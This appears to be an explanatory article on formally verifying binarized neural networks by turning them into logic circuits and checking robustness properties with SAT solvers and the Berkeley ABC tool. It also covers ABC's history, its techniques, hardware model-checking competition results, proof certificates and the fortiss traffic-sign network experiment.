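# Formal verification of neural networks with logic circuits and the ABC tool

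## Neural networks as Boolean circuits and the questions a checker can answer

Formal verification means proving, usually with the help of a program, that a system has a stated property for every input it could receive. As early as 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. Chip designers now run such proofs with automatic tools such as ABC, a public-domain system from the University of California, Berkeley, that simplifies and checks logic circuits. Its developers report in *ABC* (Brayton and Mishchenko, 2010) that it can handle designs with millions of nodes.

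A neural network is a program whose constants come from training rather than from a programmer. In a binarized neural network (BNN), every weight and neuron output is either +1 or −1. Once trained, a BNN can be represented as a circuit of logic gates, like a chip design, so tools made for chips can be applied to it. Two groups showed this independently in the autumn of 2017. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) translated the network directly into a formula for a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. In *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) first built a circuit and used ABC to process it before running the solver.

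### Testing, proof and properties

Testing checks a network's answers on a sample of inputs. A BNN with 1,000 binary inputs has 2^1000 possible inputs, roughly 10^301. A machine testing a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27. If a network passes a test on a million images, the result is therefore direct evidence about only those images, and any conclusion about other inputs requires an assumption. That assumption is often reasonable for estimating average accuracy, but it is a poor one when someone is searching for an input that fails, because that person chooses the input.

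A proof covers the untested inputs as well, but only with respect to a property that someone has written down, and "the network is right" is not such a property. Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, and, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out, that is the reason for training a network on the task at all. Narrower conditions are within reach. The usual form is an input-output property:

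{ P(x) }  r ← f(x)  { Q(x, r) }

A property requires that for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the output r = f(x) satisfies the postcondition Q. It constrains only the network's inputs and outputs, not how the network computes one from the other. A counterexample is an x for which P holds and Q fails. One much-studied network steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. One of its properties requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while one's own aircraft flies fast.

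Most of the literature concerns robustness. Narodytska and colleagues call a network F (ε, p)-robust at an input x if there is no perturbation τ with ‖τ‖ₚ ≤ ε and F(x + τ) ≠ ℓ, where ℓ is the true label of x. The subscript p selects the way of measuring distance. With p = ∞, the common choice for images, no single pixel may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. For inputs made of bits the natural distance is the number of flipped bits, and the definition becomes:

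F is locally robust at x within distance k if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ that differs from x in at most k bits.

This version compares the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on x instead of with the true label. The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies x correctly. When it misclassifies x, the true-label version fails, with τ = 0 as the counterexample. Both versions concern only inputs near a single x, while global robustness and fairness compare pairs of inputs anywhere in the input space.

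Exhaustive testing can still be infeasible when it is limited to a neighbourhood of one input. With 1,000 input bits and up to three flips, there are about 167 million neighbours, and a computer can try them all. With up to ten flips, there are more than 10^23, which is too many to try.

### One neuron, gate by gate

A BNN neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 if the sum is at least 0, otherwise −1. Now write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. The product of two values from {+1, −1} is +1 exactly when they are equal, and the logic gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal is XNOR. The neuron thus takes three steps in logic: XNOR each input with its weight, count the ones, and compare the count with a threshold. Cheng and colleagues work through a neuron with five inputs, one of which is a constant that carries the bias:

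| | Bias | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, ±1 form | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | |
| Weight, ±1 form | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Product | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | sum = 1 |
| Input, 0/1 form | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weight, 0/1 form | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| XNOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 matches |

The sum of 1 is not negative, so the neuron outputs +1. In 0/1 form there are 3 matches out of 5, which reaches the threshold of 5/2 rounded up, and the neuron outputs 1. The two calculations have to agree. If m of the n inputs match their weights, the matches contribute +m to the sum and the mismatches −(n − m), so

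sum = 2 × matches − number of inputs,

here 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. The sum is at least 0 exactly when the number of matches is at least n/2.

Verification happens after training, when the weights are fixed, which removes most of the first step. An XNOR gate with a weight of 1 returns its input unchanged, so it can be replaced by a wire, and one with a weight of 0 returns the opposite of its input, so it can be replaced by an inverter. In the example, the bias is a constant 1 with weight 0 and contributes nothing, so the neuron fires when at least three of x₁, NOT x₂, NOT x₃ and x₄ are true. Most of the gates are needed for counting. A standard one-bit adder has five gates and counting n bits takes about n adders, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 5,000 gates before the comparison. Every neuron in the layer has its own pattern of wires and inverters and, unless someone finds a way to share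 the counting, its own counter.

Real BNNs are a little messier. Between the sum and the sign there is normally a batch normalization step, which shifts and scales the sum by constants learned in training, and those constants are real numbers. Narodytska and colleagues show that they disappear. Let s be the sum of the products, b an added bias, μ and σ the mean and standard deviation from training, and α and γ the learned scale and shift. The neuron outputs +1 when

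α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0.

For positive α this rearranges to s ≥ μ − b − σγ/α. Since s is a whole number, rounding the right side up to a whole number does not change the output. A negative α reverses the inequality, and α = 0 makes the output constant. In their example, two inputs have weights +1 and −1, and b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side is about −1.27, which rounds up to −1. By the conversion rule, 2 × matches − 2 ≥ −1, so at least one input must match. The neuron, which has five real-valued constants, therefore computes exactly "x₁ OR NOT x₂".

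Connecting the neurons layer by layer gives a circuit for the whole network. The last layer keeps its sums as class scores, and the network outputs the class with the largest score. Comparing two scores again means checking whether a count reaches a threshold. Inputs that are not single bits, such as pixel intensities, are encoded as several bits each. The resulting circuit is combinational, meaning that its outputs depend only on its present inputs, and it gives the same answer as the network for every input.

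### From gates to clauses

SAT solvers do not usually read circuits. They read formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of clauses in which each clause is an OR of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. One could rewrite a circuit into this form by multiplying it out with the laws of logic, but the formula can then grow exponentially. A method from the 1960s, due to Grigori Tseitin, avoids the growth by giving the output of each gate a variable of its own and writing down, gate by gate, what a correct gate does. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, three clauses suffice:

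- (NOT c OR a): if the output is 1, then a is 1.
- (NOT c OR b): if the output is 1, then b is 1.
- (c OR NOT a OR NOT b): if both inputs are 1, the output is 1.

A two-input AND gate takes three CNF clauses, which are satisfied by exactly the values a working gate could have. A two-input OR gate also takes three. An inverter takes none, because the formula can use the negated literal wherever the inverted signal goes. This is convenient for ABC, which stores every circuit as an and-inverter graph, made only of two-input AND gates and inverters. The length of the CNF formula grows in proportion to the number of gates. Its satisfying assignments are the possible states of the circuit, including the values on its internal wires.

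The formula so far describes only the network. A second circuit encodes the property by taking the network's inputs and outputs and checking whether the precondition holds and the postcondition fails. Together, the two circuits form a miter, a circuit with a single output that is 1 exactly when the property fails. (A miter can also compare two networks and output 1 when they disagree.) For local robustness of an image classifier, the property circuit of Narodytska and colleagues would have to check that no pixel has changed by more than ε, that every pixel is still within the legal range of intensities, and that the label differs from the true one. Without the range check, the solver could return inputs that no camera can produce.

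Verifying the property means showing that the miter outputs 0 on every input. Brayton and Mishchenko describe how to do this. Simplifying the circuit sometimes reduces it to a constant 0, which proves the property. Otherwise, one adds a clause that requires the output to be 1 and runs a SAT solver. If the solver returns UNSAT, no input produces a 1 and the property is proved. If it returns SAT, it also provides an assignment, whose input values are a counterexample.

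### A check carried to the end

In a neuron with three inputs, all weights 1 and no bias, each XNOR gate acts as a wire, passing its input through unchanged. The threshold is half of three, rounded up to two, so the neuron fires when at least two inputs are 1. It therefore fires on input 111, and a checker can determine whether that output is robust to one flipped bit and whether it is robust to two.

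The network circuit needs three AND gates, a = x₁ AND x₂, b = x₁ AND x₃, c = x₂ AND x₃, and an output y = a OR b OR c. The AND gates give nine clauses and the three-input OR gives four. The miter's output is 1 when the input lies within the allowed distance of 111 and y is 0. Demanding that output therefore adds the clause (NOT y) and some clauses for the distance. "At most one flip" means that no two inputs are 0 together:

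(x₁ OR x₂), (x₁ OR x₃), (x₂ OR x₃).

This makes 17 clauses over seven variables. A solver in the tradition of DPLL, the classic algorithm for such formulas, alternates between deduction and guessing. It begins with clauses that contain a single literal, because they leave no choice. Here (NOT y) sets y to 0. The clauses of the OR gate then force a, b and c to 0, and the third clause of each AND gate shrinks to a ban on one pair of ones:

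(NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂), (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₃), (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃).

Nothing more follows by deduction, so the solver guesses x₁ = 1. The bans then force x₂ and x₃ to 0, which violates (x₂ OR x₃). If x₁ = 0 instead, the distance clauses force x₂ and x₃ to 1, which violates the last ban. Both branches fail, so the solver returns UNSAT, which means the neuron is robust to any single flipped bit at 111. Each contradiction ruled out four of the eight inputs at once, without checking them individually. This is the source of the solver's advantage over testing when there are 2^1000 inputs.

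For two flips, the three distance clauses give way to one, (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃), since at least one input must keep its 1. The solver again guesses x₁ = 1 and derives x₂ = x₃ = 0, and this time no clause objects. The verdict is SAT, with the counterexample 100, which differs from 111 in two bits and leaves the neuron silent. With eight inputs one can confirm both verdicts by hand:

| Input | Neuron output | Flips from 111 | Miter, one flip allowed | Miter, two flips allowed |
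|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Larger formulas may not be solved so quickly. Cheng and colleagues prove that verifying a BNN is NP-complete, meaning that solutions are quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case. Their proof reverses the translation, turning logic into neurons. The clause (x₃ OR NOT x₅ OR x₆) becomes the weighted sum −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − x₇ − 1, with x₇ held at +1. If the clause is false, the sum is +1 and the neuron outputs +1. If the clause is true, the sum is at most −1 and the neuron outputs −1. An input that makes every neuron in a layer output −1 therefore solves the original formula, so a fast verifier for one-layer BNNs could solve every SAT problem quickly. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural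 Networks* (2026) shows that even asking whether any input makes a two-class BNN answer +1 is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case even for the simplest kind of question, and only experiments can show how hard typical cases are.

### What a verdict covers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time and memory. Checking the circuit encoding of a BNN with a correct SAT solver is both sound and complete because the encoding is exact. An inexact encoding can produce a false proof if it misses some of the network's behaviour, and false alarms if it adds behaviour the network doesn't have.

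Albarghouthi's encoding of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that many networks use in place of the sign, is sound but incomplete. It covers the curve with boxes. For an input above 1, for example, the output may be anything between 0.73 and 1. The true curve lies inside the boxes, so a proof about the boxes holds for the network. However, a counterexample may rely on a point in a box that is not on the curve. People accept this incompleteness because approximate methods, which push ranges of values through the network instead of searching for single assignments, scale to much larger networks.

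A verifier based on a sound algorithm can also give wrong answers because of bugs in its code. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the annual competitions for neural network verifiers have repeatedly returned wrong conclusions. Anyone can check a SAT verdict by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT verdict comes with no such input. Users must then either trust the solver or require a proof certificate, a record of the solver's reasoning that a simpler program can check.

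A correct UNSAT result proves only the property as written. The proof for the toy neuron covers four inputs, 111 and its three neighbours, and does not show how the neuron behaves around 010. An image classifier that is provably robust to small changes in brightness may still fail on a rotated picture, and no list of such conditions is ever complete. Albarghouthi, like some other researchers, thinks that writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

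The verdict also covers only the network as encoded. A camera, a resizing step or the code that turns pixels into bits lies outside the proof unless someone encodes it as well. For networks that compute with floating-point numbers, a verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic may certify a network that is not robust when a machine runs it with rounding. BNNs mostly avoid this problem because counting bits involves no rounding, but rounding can still matter at the folded threshold. In the two-input example, the exact cut-off is about −1.27 and the possible sums are −2, 0 and 2, so no plausible rounding error changes the neuron's output. If a cut-off fell almost exactly on a possible sum, a device that computes batch normalization in floating point could produce a different output for that sum than the verified circuit.

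## ABC: how the tool proves a property of an industrial circuit

ABC checks miters and also does logic synthesis, which is the older of its two jobs. Logic synthesis is the step in chip design that turns a description of what a circuit should compute into a small, fast arrangement of gates. Robert Brayton's group at Berkeley had written synthesis programs since the 1980s, and its system SIS (1987–1991) was for many years the common base of academic research in the field. SIS reached a plateau in the mid-1990s. In the early 2000s, while working on MVSIS, a system for logic with more than two signal values, the group tried the and-inverter graph, a data structure that Andreas Kuehlmann and his colleagues at IBM had promoted for verification. It suited synthesis as well. Brayton and Mishchenko recount that the group went back to two-valued logic in the summer of 2005 and began ABC.

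Synthesis can rearrange a million gates and introduce an error anywhere, so ABC's developers added a checker that compares the circuit before and after. Property checking also works on a miter, so in 2008 they entered their equivalence checker in the hardware model checking competition, where programs try to prove or refute properties of circuits within a time limit. The checker won two of the three categories.

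The full title of the 2010 paper calls ABC "An Academic Industrial-Strength Verification Tool". ABC is academic in that anyone can use it for free, as a shared platform for building and comparing algorithms. "Industrial-strength" refers mainly to the size of the designs it can handle, since ABC could process designs on which SIS did not finish after many hours. Brayton and Mishchenko also write that its model checker "can rival some commercial offerings", but they give no head-to-head comparison with a commercial model checker. Industry was interested enough to help fund the work. Besides the US National Science Foundation and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, Brayton and Mishchenko thank 15 industrial sponsors, including the chip makers Intel and IBM, the makers of programmable chips Xilinx, Altera, Actel, Tabula and Abound Logic, and the design-tool companies Synopsys, Mentor Graphics,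 Magma, Atrenta and Calypto.

### And-inverter graphs

In an and-inverter graph (AIG), only the AND gates are nodes. Inverters are marks on the connections. Other gates have to be rewritten using AND gates and inverters. For example, a OR b equals NOT (NOT a AND NOT b), which takes one node and three marks.

The uniformity saves memory. A minimal version of the data structure needs 8 bytes per node, enough for two numbers that identify the node's inputs. A circuit with a million nodes therefore takes about 8 megabytes and can fit in a processor's cache, which lets ABC run a large circuit on many inputs quickly. In a test by Brayton and Mishchenko, ABC ran a design with 1.3 million nodes on 2,560 random input patterns in 12 seconds.

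One function can have many AIGs. The toy neuron with three inputs, here called a, b and c, fires when at least two of them are 1. With a product for AND and a plus sign for OR, two ways of writing it are

f = ab + c(a + b)

g = ab + (ac + bc)

The formula f takes four AND nodes, one each for ab, a + b, c(a + b) and the final OR. The formula g takes five, one each for ab, ac, bc, ac + bc and the final OR.

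ABC keeps every AIG free of duplicates by structural hashing. Before it creates an AND node, it looks up the pair of inputs in a table and reuses any existing node with that pair. Suppose both versions of the neuron go into one graph, f first. When ABC builds g, it finds ab in the table and adds only the other four nodes, so the graph has eight nodes instead of nine. Hashing also removes constants. If a property fixes c at 0, the node for c(a + b) becomes 0, the final OR reduces to ab, and one AND node is left. A local robustness check may fix many inputs this way, and ABC removes any logic that depends only on them before any search begins.

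Structural hashing merges only nodes with identical inputs, so it does not detect that c(a + b) and ac + bc are the same function. Rewriting can detect some of these equivalences. For each node, ABC picks small sets of signals, usually up to four, through which every path from the circuit's inputs to the node must pass. It works out the node's function in terms of those signals and looks for a smaller AIG with the same function, using the hash table to find parts that already exist elsewhere in the circuit. For the output of g, {a, b, c} is such a set, and the four-node version can replace the five-node one. Each replacement is local and takes little computation, so ABC can go over the whole circuit many times.

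The README file for ABC, Brayton and Mishchenko's tool, includes a small demonstration on a test circuit with 257 inputs and 224 outputs. Rewriting reduces the circuit from 2,396 AND nodes to 1,851, or by 23 percent, in 0.18 seconds. ABC then takes another 0.41 seconds to prove that the smaller circuit computes the same outputs as the original.

### SAT sweeping

That equivalence proof relies on SAT sweeping, which finds internal nodes that have the same value as each other on every input and merges them. ABC first simulates the circuit on some inputs, and nodes that agree on all of them become candidates for merging. For each pair of candidates, a SAT solver searches for an input on which they differ. If it returns UNSAT, no such input exists, so ABC merges the nodes. If it finds one, ABC simulates the circuit on that input too, which may rule out other candidate pairs.

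The two versions of the toy neuron illustrate the procedure. The table gives the values of seven signals on four inputs, written in the order abc, and on a fifth input introduced later.

| Signal | 101 | 011 | 110 | 001 | Added later: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c(a + b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ac + bc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
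| f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After four inputs, ab looks equal to NOT c, and a + b looks equal to the neuron's output, but both guesses are wrong. ABC works from the inputs towards the outputs, so it first uses the SAT solver to check whether ab and NOT c can differ. The solver might return 100, an input on which they do. On this input, a + b also differs from f and g, so ABC can reject the second guess without another SAT call.

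ABC next uses the SAT solver to check whether c(a + b) and ac + bc can differ. The solver returns UNSAT, so ABC merges them. The last nodes of f and g now have the same inputs, so structural hashing merges them without further search. The miter compares f and g with an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. Both inputs now come from the same node, so the gate simplifies to 0, which proves that the circuits are equivalent. The proof took two SAT calls, both comparing internal nodes.

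Working in this order saves a lot of time on a large miter, because comparing two nodes near the inputs involves only a small part of the circuit, and each merge makes later checks smaller. Brayton and Mishchenko report that simplifying the miter by synthesis first also makes the check substantially faster, since it removes the shallow equivalences before the difficult SAT calls start. The benefit depends on how similar the two circuits are internally. When the miter consists of one network and a property, there is no second copy to match, so sweeping can find only redundancy within the network.

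*Going Places with ABC*, a set of tutorial slides by ABC's developers at the Berkeley Logic Synthesis and Verification Group, lists three options for a miter without memory. The command `sat` runs a built-in SAT solver on it directly, `fraig -p` sweeps it before solving, and `cnf` writes the clauses to a file for an external solver.

### An industrial proof, stage by stage

Most chips contain memory as well as gates. A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a new value at each clock tick, and the values of all flip-flops together form the state of the circuit. A property usually has to hold in every reachable state, meaning every state the circuit can get into from its starting state under some sequence of inputs. A single SAT call on the gates is not enough to check this, because it may find a state in which the property fails but which the circuit never reaches.

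Brayton and Mishchenko print the log of one complete proof. The miter has 532 inputs, one output, 2,389 flip-flops and 12,049 AND nodes, but they don't identify the design or the property. Its flip-flops have more than 10^719 possible states. The command `prove` ran through the stages below automatically.

| After this stage | Inputs | Outputs | Flip-flops | AND nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 532 | 1 | 2,389 | 12,049 |
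| Retiming and simplification | 532 | 1 | 2,335 | 10,607 |
| Phase abstraction | 283 | 2 | 1,460 | 8,911 |
| Abstraction of flip-flops | 1,624 | 2 | 119 | 1,716 |
| Trimming and simplification | 158 | 2 | 119 | 731 |
| Speculation | 158 | 26 | 119 | 578 |
| Last simplification and trimming | 86 | 24 | 119 | 513 |

**Simplification.** ABC moved flip-flops across gates to places where fewer were needed (retiming), merged those that always hold the same value, and rewrote the gates between flip-flops. This removed only 54 flip-flops. Phase abstraction removed more. ABC found behaviour that repeats every two clock cycles and transformed the circuit so that one step covers both cycles. This removed the flip-flops whose values matter only in the middle of a step. The number of outputs rose to two because the property must hold in both cycles.

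**Abstraction.** ABC next replaced 1,341 of the remaining 1,460 flip-flops with free inputs, which may take any value at any time. This raised the number of inputs from 283 to 1,624. As with the boxes around the sigmoid, a proof for the looser circuit also holds for the original, but a counterexample might not, because it could depend on values that the removed flip-flops never produce.

ABC then used bounded model checking to test whether the abstraction had removed too much of the circuit. This method makes one copy of the circuit for each clock cycle, connects the copies in a chain and uses a SAT solver to search for a failure in any cycle. The solver found none in the first 51 cycles. The developers write that this "gives us good confidence" in the abstraction, but the check doesn't rule out a failure in a later cycle. Most of the new inputs had no effect on the property, and trimming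 reduced them to 158.

**Speculation.** In this stage ABC merged signals that it assumed, but had not yet proved, were equal in all reachable states. For each assumption it added an output that becomes 1 if the two signals ever differ, which added 24 outputs to the existing two. The assumptions can be checked on the merged circuit because it behaves exactly like the unmerged one until an assumption first fails, and that failure would show at one of the new outputs. A quick proof attempt succeeded for two of the 26 outputs, and bounded model checking found no failure at the others in 1,999 cycles.

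**The final proof.** ABC had to prove that the 24 remaining outputs stay 0 forever. It first tried binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no tests on single bits. Starting from the initial state, the method repeatedly adds all states reachable in one more step until it finds no new ones. The graph can grow very large along the way, so ABC limited the attempt to a million nodes and 75 seconds. The attempt ended without a proof because these limits were too low.

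Interpolation proved the property. A SAT solver first shows that no failure occurs within a few steps. ABC then uses the solver's proof to derive a simpler condition that holds in every state reachable in one step and rules out a failure in the remaining steps. It repeats the check from all states that meet this condition, including some that the circuit may never reach. When a round adds no new states, the combined condition holds in every reachable state, and so does the property. The log ends with UNSAT after about 458 seconds on a Lenovo laptop with 3 gigabytes of memory.

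By then the circuit had only about 4 percent of its original AND nodes and 5 percent of its flip-flops. ABC had made quick attempts at a proof between the earlier stages, but all of them failed, so the simplification was essential for this design. The developers chose this example themselves, so competition results are better evidence of how often the sequence succeeds on other designs.

### What carries over to a neural network

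The circuit of a feed-forward network is combinational, meaning it has no flip-flops, so a single SAT query covers all its behaviour. Structural hashing, rewriting, the trimming of unused inputs, SAT sweeping and SAT solving all apply to it, and BDDs may work if it is small. Retiming, phase abstraction, bounded model checking and interpolation do not apply, because they are for circuits with flip-flops. The largest reduction in the industrial run came from removing flip-flops, so the run is not evidence that a BNN would shrink by a similar factor. The 23 percent reduction in the README demonstration is the closer comparison because that circuit has no memory, but it is also a single circuit unrelated to neural networks.

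The roughly 5,000 gates that count the matches of a neuron with 1,000 inputs become about 7,000 AND nodes, because each exclusive-OR gate takes three. Two such neurons together have more nodes than the whole industrial miter. Even a neural network of modest width is therefore a large circuit compared with this example, although size alone does not determine how hard a proof is.

ABC's engines for circuits with memory become relevant when a network's outputs influence its later inputs. A recurrent network feeds some of its neurons' outputs back in at the next time step. A network that steers a machine receives the machine's new position as its next input. In both cases the system has a state, and the interesting questions are about what happens after any number of steps.

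ABC has since added property directed reachability (PDR) for such cases. *AutoPDR* (2026) describes ABC's version. The method maintains a series of conditions F₀, F₁, … , Fₖ. F₀ describes the starting states, and each later Fᵢ covers at least all states reachable in up to i steps. A SAT solver looks for a state in Fₖ from which one more step violates the property. If there is one, PDR works backwards and tries to show that the circuit cannot reach that state. If this succeeds, PDR generalises the reason into a clause that excludes many similar states. If the backward search reaches a starting state instead, PDR has found a counterexample. Once two neighbouring conditions are identical, no step leads out of the states they describe, so the property always holds.

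ABC's PDR is still a common baseline, but it is no longer the best implementation. In *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025), it solved 212 of 317 problems from the 2019 hardware competition, 221 of 324 from 2020 and 157 of 318 from 2024. The researchers' own implementation of ordinary PDR solved 233, 231 and 175, and their version with extended resolution did better still.

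### ABC in 2025 and 2026

Brayton died in January 2025, at the age of 91. Alan Mishchenko is ABC's main author and, according to its README, maintains it. Many engineers run ABC indirectly through Yosys, an open-source program that turns hardware descriptions into gates and uses ABC to optimise logic. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) let agents based on large language models modify ABC's source code to improve its synthesis.

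In 2026 ABC became part of SPEC CPU, a widely used set of programs for measuring processor speed. According to SPEC's *829.abc_s*, the benchmark uses a copy of the code from August 2023, which Mishchenko submitted. That version can optimise an industrial design with 100,000 gates and 10,000 memory elements in about a minute. ABC's inclusion shows that it is a realistic example of computationally demanding engineering software, but provides little evidence about its ability to prove properties, because the test runs consist of typical synthesis tasks.

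The hardware model checking competition is a better guide to how well ABC proves properties. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that ABC had dominated the track for bit-level circuits since 2008. It won again in 2020. The competition then paused until 2024, when new rules required a certificate with every verdict, and ABC could not take part because it produces none for its proofs. A newer program, ric3, won. Froleyks and colleagues also ran both programs on the computers from 2020. On that year's problems, ric3 solved 36 more than ABC and was faster on 247 of the 256 that both solved.

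In 2025 the organisers entered ABC themselves, outside the ranking, in its 2020 competition version. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, give these results for the four strongest programs on 330 problems, with an hour for each:

| Program | Solved | Counterexamples | Proofs | Verdicts that passed the certificate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
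| ric3 | 274 | 99 | 175 | 274 |
| ric3-multi | 271 | 101 | 170 | 266 |
| ABC, 2020 version | 255 | 88 | 167 | 80 |
| supercar | 255 | 97 | 158 | 255 |

A five-year-old version of ABC thus still tied for third place by problems solved, and it was the fastest program on 35 of them. These problems all concern safety, the requirement that something bad never happens. ABC does less well on liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. It solved 182 of 264 liveness problems, against 220 for its only rival, nuXmv. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that ABC performed worse than a new method on properties over time. The method trains a small neural network as a proof that the circuit has the property, then checks that proof with a solver. On 194 hardware problems, it completed on average 60 percent more tasks than ABC in the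 same time, and 34 percent more than nuXmv. These rankings measure how well programs handle circuits with memory, so they matter little for a feed-forward network, which has none.

### Errors and certificates

According to the last column of the table, eight of ABC's 88 counterexamples were incorrect. Those circuits did not violate the property when the organisers simulated them on the inputs ABC had supplied. Preiner and colleagues do not report whether the eight circuits were safe or whether ABC was right that they violated the property but gave the wrong inputs. Neither would be a soundness error, which would require a false proof.

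Nobody checked the 167 proofs in this way, because ABC supplies no certificates for them. However, at least one other program also returned a verdict on 253 of the 255 problems ABC solved, so a false proof would probably have contradicted another program's counterexample, and the organisers report no such conflict. But according to the README in an older copy of ABC, there is "no comprehensive regression test". The program is also very large, with a size that SPEC lists as 989, apparently in thousands of lines of code.

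Certificates exposed bugs in other model checkers too. Before the 2024 competition, the organisers tested the entrants on many automatically generated circuits, and at first every program produced invalid certificates. Even after repairs, 44 of the 1,536 certificates from the competition were wrong. The certificate for a proof is a second circuit with its own property, which must be at least as strong as the original property. A checker uses SAT calls to confirm that this property holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that the second circuit follows the behaviour of the first. For ric3, checking all certificates added 34 percent to the running time. To produce such certificates, ABC would need to justify each of its many simplification steps in this form. Researchers are extending certificates to more of these steps, as in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026).

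A user can avoid this problem for a feed-forward network. Its miter needs only one SAT question, so the user can have ABC write the clauses to a file and run a separate solver that records its reasoning. The main SAT competition has required such records since 2016 (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, 2025). The record certifies that the clauses have no solution, but not that they describe the network, so an error in ABC's rewriting or translation would go unnoticed. Exporting the miter before rewriting removes the need to trust the rewriting, but gives the solver a larger formula.

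## The fortiss traffic-sign experiment: a binarized network checked through ABC

The main published case of ABC helping to check a property of a neural network comes from fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute in Munich. Cheng and colleagues wanted to verify BNNs for embedded devices, the small computers inside cars and machines, which have little power and may control something dangerous. They released the first version of their paper on 9 October 2017 and published it as a short paper at a conference in Oxford in July 2018.

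Giving every neuron its own circuit was not enough to verify the networks in the paper's case studies, which had thousands of inputs and hidden neurons. Much of the paper therefore deals with factoring, a way of shrinking the circuit, and the experiments compare solving times with and without it.

### From a trained network to a verdict

The fortiss tool takes a trained BNN in a format based on Neon, a deep learning framework from Intel Nervana, and writes a circuit in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each neuron becomes a module, and the modules differ only in their weights and biases. They are connected in layers to form the network, and another module evaluates the property.

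Cheng and colleagues state the property as a risk, φ_risk, which describes the behaviour that must not occur. The property module outputs 1 when it does occur, and together with the network it forms the miter. Four programs then take the network from training to a verdict:

| Stage | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building the miter | fortiss tool | Verilog file |
| Translating the miter | Yosys and ABC | CNF formula |
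| Solving the formula | CryptoMiniSat 5 | UNSAT, or SAT with an input that triggers the risk |

ABC thus helped produce the formula but not solve it. Cheng and colleagues note that they ran none of ABC's further optimization commands, such as `refactor`, which restructures larger pieces of logic than rewriting does. ABC merges duplicate nodes whenever it builds an AIG, so some simplification probably still happened. But nobody applied rewriting or SAT sweeping to these networks, and the experiment doesn't show how well ABC's provers would handle them.

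Cheng and colleagues don't explain this choice. Lack of contact with ABC's developers wasn't the reason, since they thank Alan Mishchenko for his support with the tool. They planned to write the clauses directly in future, without third-party tools such as Yosys, and expected to save a lot of time by avoiding repeated transformations.

### Sharing the counting

The neurons of a fully connected layer all receive the same inputs. If two of them also have the same weights on some of those inputs, they have the same number of matches there, so one counter can serve both. Trained real-valued weights are almost never exactly equal, but binarized weights have only two possible values, so even neurons with unrelated weights have the same weight on about half of their inputs.

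A factoring is a pair (I, J), where I is a set of at least two neurons in one layer and J is a set of inputs. On each input in J, all neurons in I must have the same weight, though this weight may change from one input to the next. Without sharing, each of the |I| neurons counts its matches over the |J| inputs. With sharing, the circuit does it once, so

saving = (|I| − 1) · |J|.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons and six inputs, numbered 0 to 5, where input 0 is the constant bias. Neurons 1 and 2 share a count over inputs 0 and 2, and neurons 2 and 3 share a count over inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5. The weights below are one pattern that allows this sharing, shown with an arbitrary input.

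| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Weights of neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weights of neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weights of neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On inputs 0 and 2, neurons 1 and 2 both have two matches. On the other four inputs, neurons 2 and 3 both have one match. Neuron 2 can get its total by adding the two shared counts, 2 + 1 = 3. Neuron 1 still needs a count of its own over four inputs, and neuron 3 needs one over two inputs. Separate counters would process 3 × 6 = 18 comparisons, while the shared version processes 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 12. The formula gives the same saving:

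(2 − 1) · 2 + (2 − 1) · 4 = 6.

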